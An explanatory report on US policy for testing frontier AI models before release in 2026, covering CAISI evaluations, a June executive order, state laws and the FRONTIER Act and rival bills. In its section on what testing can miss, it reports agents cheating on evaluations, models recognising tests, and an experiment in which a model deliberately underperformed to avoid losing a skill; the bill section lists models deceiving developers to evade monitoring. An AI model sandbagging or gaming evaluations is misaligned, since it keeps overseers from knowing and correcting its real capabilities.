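Suppose that 40 novices try a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help and 40 others try it with only a search engine. Twelve succeed with the model (30%) and six without it (15%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the evaluators would need about 120 people in each group, and it is hard to recruit and supervise 240 people in the few weeks before a release.

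Official methods for such studies are still at an early stage. On 24 November NIST published a first public draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February.

Somebody then has to judge whether the results justify delaying the model, adding safeguards or releasing it as planned. No formula can settle this, because a model might outscore experts on written questions and still be of little use to a novice who cannot keep a cell culture alive. Specialists can also reasonably disagree about which obstacle matters most.

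### What CAISI has published

The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The model solved 45% of 40 cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested, a difference of only four challenges.

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro shows the agency's methods in more detail, although the model's Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had already released it. DeepSeek's report had presented V4 Pro as competitive with leading American models. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance so that the results could not influence its choice. NIST found that V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's report suggested on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with unpublished questions.

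Overall, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The cyber benchmark had 285 capture-the-flag challenges. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that V4 Pro scored 32%, estimated from a subset of them, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

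To compare models over time, CAISI combines benchmarks on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, as NIST (2026) explains in a later assessment. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the cyber challenges alone they were

32 ÷ 68 = 0.47 for V4 Pro, and 46 ÷ 54 = 0.85 for Opus 4.6

so Opus had about 1.8 times the odds, which corresponds to roughly 100 points.

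Some users of the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to the choice of benchmarks. Choosing tests in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping inconvenient results, but not from picking tests on which it expects a foreign model to do badly. The suspicion is understandable because CAISI is also supposed to promote American technology abroad, but evidence from Britain makes it less convincing. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 separately on cyber tasks and put it four to seven months behind.

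The 32% and eight-month figures compare models with each other, which is useful for tracking progress. A water company can't use them to work out how likely an attack has become, so anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs the threat model.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began work on a new executive order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and from technology executives. The order he signed on 2 June allows the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in a leaked draft, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.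 Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with cyber risks and leaves out biological and chemical ones. It sets up the review as follows:

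- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
- The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
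- The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, although many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

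If a hacking benchmark were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and criminals could learn from the tasks. But keeping it secret prevents companies from predicting whether their models will qualify, and nobody outside the process can tell whether the NSA treats competitors alike.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, therefore calls it "voluntary in form".

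### How voluntary the review has been

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, but these led to the models' removal from public access altogether. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable to the public.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's consent meant little because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes the order as an involuntary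 preapproval regime.

OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a cautious launch. The lack of published rules is harder to defend than the action against Mythos, which the Center for American Progress accepts may have been legitimate. A drug company that the FDA turns down knows which law applies and can challenge the decision, but an AI developer under this system has no published standard to cite. Officials could also favour a friendly company without anyone outside finding out.

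The White House presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described its contents based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and a log of who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single agency in charge.

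Participants could not photograph or scan the document, so companies have had to rely partly on memory. Firms that were not invited know even less, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported discontent among smaller developers. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers. Public evidence therefore does not show how many models have gone through the review since August, or whether the review has changed any of them.

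CAISI has lost some of its independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to White House advisers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer issued reports on the safety of particular models. Critics fear that officials will tone down findings to please the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the center more influence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

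### What testing before release can miss

An evaluation shows what the evaluators managed to get a model to do. Users have longer to experiment and may connect the model to tools that did not exist during the test, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is less reassuring than it seems. When failures are rare, even a test without any only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, as miles driven without a failure do for robotaxis.

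Scores can also be too high. An agent with internet access may find the published solution to a challenge instead of working it out. CAISI's "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations" discusses this problem. Evaluators can catch some of this cheating by reading transcripts of what the agent did, but long tasks produce long transcripts.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is guessing. Models have also hidden abilities under artificial conditions. In a 2024 experiment by the research group Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34% after it read a document warning that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored too well. Nobody has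 shown that a model has concealed a dangerous ability from a government evaluator. If one had, its low score would look the same as a real inability, so evaluators need other evidence, such as how the model performs after extra training on the same tasks.

Some harms appear only in use, such as the effect of months of conversation on a lonely teenager, which capture-the-flag challenges don't measure. A model can also do damage before its release, while its developer is using it internally. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed this gap in the August framework. The administration had encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a developer may have been using a model for months before officials see it.

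The research institute Data & Society points out that most AI systems in use are not frontier models. A review like this one would not have covered Epic's sepsis formula, Rite Aid's face matching or Michigan's fraud software. The chatbots in the Garcia and Raine cases are closer to the frontier, but CAISI does not concentrate on emotional dependence. Frontier testing may be worth doing to guard against rare disasters, but it does not replace testing the tools that employers, hospitals and benefit offices use.

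### The cost against rivals

The main objection to review is that it delays American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release threaten to slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling models abroad.

A fixed delay sets developers back less than this suggests. If American developers are five months ahead and each new model waits one month for review, the models on sale will be four months ahead. The lead will not shrink by another month with every release, because researchers keep working on the next model during the review. The 90-day review in the leaked draft would cut the same lead to two months, so the industry had a real reason to fight for the shorter period.

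The lead is also shrinking. AISI measured a gap in cyber abilities of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with four to seven months for GLM-5.2. A month's delay therefore uses up a larger share of the lead than it used to. The delay would do more harm if the framework's limits on access apply to the developer's own researchers, who may need the model to build the next one. A company that has to wait while an American competitor sells its product can also lose customers, no matter how far behind Chinese developers are.

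But the narrowing gap also makes early access more useful. If a new American model can find weaknesses in hospital software, a downloadable model may be able to do the same within months, and no government can recall it. A bank or hospital that gets the American model a month before the public can find and repair some of its own weaknesses first. This supports a short review with many defenders among the trusted partners, but not a long delay, since attackers will soon have something similar.

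Uncertainty is probably a bigger burden on companies than the 30-day review. A company can include the review in its schedule, as the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider, but it cannot plan for export controls that take a product away from its customers after launch. In May the James Madison Institute, which opposes licensing, favoured having companies share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, without new legislation. It feared that a formal checkpoint would become a political tool. The events of June showed that an informal checkpoint can become one too, and officials face fewer limits on how they use it without a statute.

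### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI has proposed a mandatory evaluation with a deadline after which the developer may release its model. This would extend testing to companies that now stay out of it and protect all developers from indefinite delay. The proposal would suit OpenAI, which can afford a compliance team and has already had a launch held up, but that is not a reason to reject it.

A center with CAISI's budget could easily miss deadlines when several companies release models in the same month. A model that nobody had finished testing would then go on sale looking as if it had passed. Under American drug law before 1962, the FDA had a similar deadline of 60 days, and Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock.

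A deadline for AI models would need a similar provision, at least for developers that supply the model late or withhold the version without safeguards. Congress would also have to fund enough evaluators and decide whether a bad result could block a release, as some bills on frontier developers would allow. Drug companies have funded part of the FDA's reviews through fees since 1992, and AI developers could help fund testing the same way. They would not choose their evaluators, unlike employers who buy bias audits in New York.

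## Laws for frontier developers, from California to the FRONTIER Act

Government testing of frontier models is still formally voluntary, so the binding American duties on their developers come from the states. California was the first to try to impose them, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, and a year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53.

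### What California kept and dropped

SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

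Newsom objected that the bill judged models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. The objection has some merit, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold.

SB 53 kept incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and the written protocol, which large developers must now publish as a "frontier AI framework". It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audit. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it largely decides what to put in it.

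*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way for legislators to avoid choosing between acting early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people unprotected. The state makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have followed California's model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

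| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers |
| Publication | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
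| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; starts on 1 January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |

For a company just above California's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 18 hours' revenue. The law's reporting rules also have a gap, because stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) or a loss of control count as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A developer whose model escapes its controls and hurts nobody may therefore not have to report it to the state, unless the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

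### The federal bill's three tiers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covered subjects ranging from AI literacy to international standards. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. The group wanted the bill to leave more room for state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

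The two representatives introduced the part on frontier models separately on 23 July. Trahan said it would deliver "commonsense transparency", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

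The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any, with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Registration; public safety framework; yearly audit; regular reports on risks from internal use |
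| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. One that spent $3 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no required framework or audit, however dangerous the model was.

The computing threshold may become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. A frontier model can therefore fall below 10²⁶ operations. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

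### One model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a very large developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would already have had to register with a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. It would also have to publish a framework explaining which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which California does not do.

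While its own staff use the model, the company must normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks every three months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

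The company does not need anyone's approval to release a model, but by the day of release it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions and the results of its risk assessments.

An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed its framework. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, reports at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The verification organisation has the more important job, because a company could follow a reckless framework and still pass its audit.

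The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose that the model should bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so the model passes, although many people would refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster. At 6% the expected loss would be $60 billion and the model would fail. Evaluators have no reliable way to tell 1% from 6% for an event that has never happened, so the result would depend heavily on their judgement.

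If the organisation recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the organisation then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the outcome within 30 days of the original report. An unfavourable opinion does not in itself take the model off the market.

### When something goes wrong

The bill defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

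- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the bill, theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt, which closes the gap in California's law. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent that briefly ignored its instructions was still under control.

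A company must report an incident, such as the unauthorized copying of a new model's weights, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation can postpone the report. The federal order on robotaxi crashes is stricter, because its deadline runs from the moment a company hears of a crash. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

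If the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's release, its development or the company's own use of it. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Disobeying either can cost $10 million a day.

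The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issues a final order. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales without ever getting a ruling on whether the evidence justified the order.

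### What states could no longer do

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States could still protect children, set rules for their own agencies and regulate companies that use AI, so most of Colorado's new law on automated decisions would probably survive.

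The clause blocks state rules for anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. If a smaller model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer would not have to give the federal government a safety report, and no state could require one. Congress could avoid this by blocking state rules only for developers that the federal rules cover.

### The rival bills

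On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill, has not formally signed on to the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

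Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors followed it with a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

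The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029.

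Senators have their own proposals. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would have barred developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and fined violators at least $1 million a day. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before each release. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 prompted a separate bill on emergency shutdowns.

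*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes two main elements of the Senate talks that stalled in September. Developers would have had a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would have been able to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

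| Proposal | Who would test | Power to stop a model | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | No deployment without taking part in testing | Introduced, September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Trahan's revision | Licensed private organisations | Government could block dangerous models | Summary published, November 2026 |
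| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Draft text published, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Approval needed before release | Introduced |
| Senate talks | Disputed | Government could block a release | No published text |

None of these federal bills has passed either chamber, and only the three state laws have been enacted. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

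Democrats will then control both houses, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. That should help Trahan and Schiff and make it harder to override state laws. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Any sponsor will still need Republican votes, so Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act may matter more than one member's support usually would.

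### Is transparency enough?

Supporters of transparency laws can reasonably say that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard for a frontier model looks like. Transparency laws don't require a regulator to predict which model will be dangerous. A published framework lets researchers compare companies, and if a company breaks its own promises, a future plaintiff has useful evidence. A company can also be fined for a false report.

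Its weakness is that a company can tell the truth and release the model anyway. A company can also change its framework. The July FRONTIER Act gives a developer 30 days after a major change to publish its reasons, so it could loosen a threshold and release a model that would have failed the old one before explaining why. The federal minimum requirements would limit this only if they were strict.

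Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government to write the standards and independent auditors to check compliance.

Anthropic met similar criticism in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

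A power to stop releases can also do harm, because officials may block a safe and useful model or punish a company they dislike. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed how suddenly they can act. The July bill is meant to limit this danger by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as espionage. The bill also defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk loosely, as one that is "present or impending", with no minimum probability.

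Even so, the case for some power to stop a model seems stronger. Reports can inform later laws, but they don't protect people from a dangerous model already on sale. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and written findings protect against abuse of that power better than the unpublished procedure the White House uses now. But emergency orders cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded, so checks on such models work only before release.

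### Can evaluators be independent?

All these plans need someone competent to judge a developer's safety work, and most such people depend on developers in some way. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access and computing credits, and it still needs their permission for internal access.

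In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

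An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can therefore still criticise it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their AI research. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's conclusion. Five days later Anthropic said it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

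The FRONTIER Act handles redactions sensibly. Companies could still withhold trade secrets from the public, but federal officials, who have no commercial interest, could see the complete assessment and review any redaction that seemed too broad.

The dismissals at OpenAI are harder to address by statute. On 9 October the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI said the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

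Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while believing that safety requires it. But evaluators rely on staff to tell them which documents to ask for. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

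California's law protects certain safety staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible colleagues about a catastrophic danger, but it does not cover warnings to outside evaluators. The July FRONTIER Act gives verification organisations access to a company's personnel but has no section protecting those employees from retaliation. Congress could add one that covers anything an employee tells a licensed evaluator in confidence.

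The other difficulty is that verification organisations depend on the developers they check for business. The bill requires them to prove their independence from the industry, disclose their funding, and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes first. But the company still chooses its organisation. Only a handful of developers are in the top tier, and an organisation with two clients would lose half its business if one left. The Under Secretary could instead assign the organisations and pay them from a fee on developers, as in the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat.

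The bill also shields these organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct. Hardly anyone would accept the job without some protection, because it might bring a trillion-dollar claim. But the shield means that a careless organisation mainly risks losing its licence, and it might collect fees for years before anyone noticed a mistake about a rare disaster.

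Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have to please their superiors instead of a client, which is a real concern because the White House has reportedly taken closer control of CAISI. They may also hope to work for the companies later, because the field is small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would reduce this conflict of interest but make it harder to recruit them.

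Developers may have to choose their auditors before Congress settles any of this. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. With less than four weeks to do it, many will probably turn to firms they already know.
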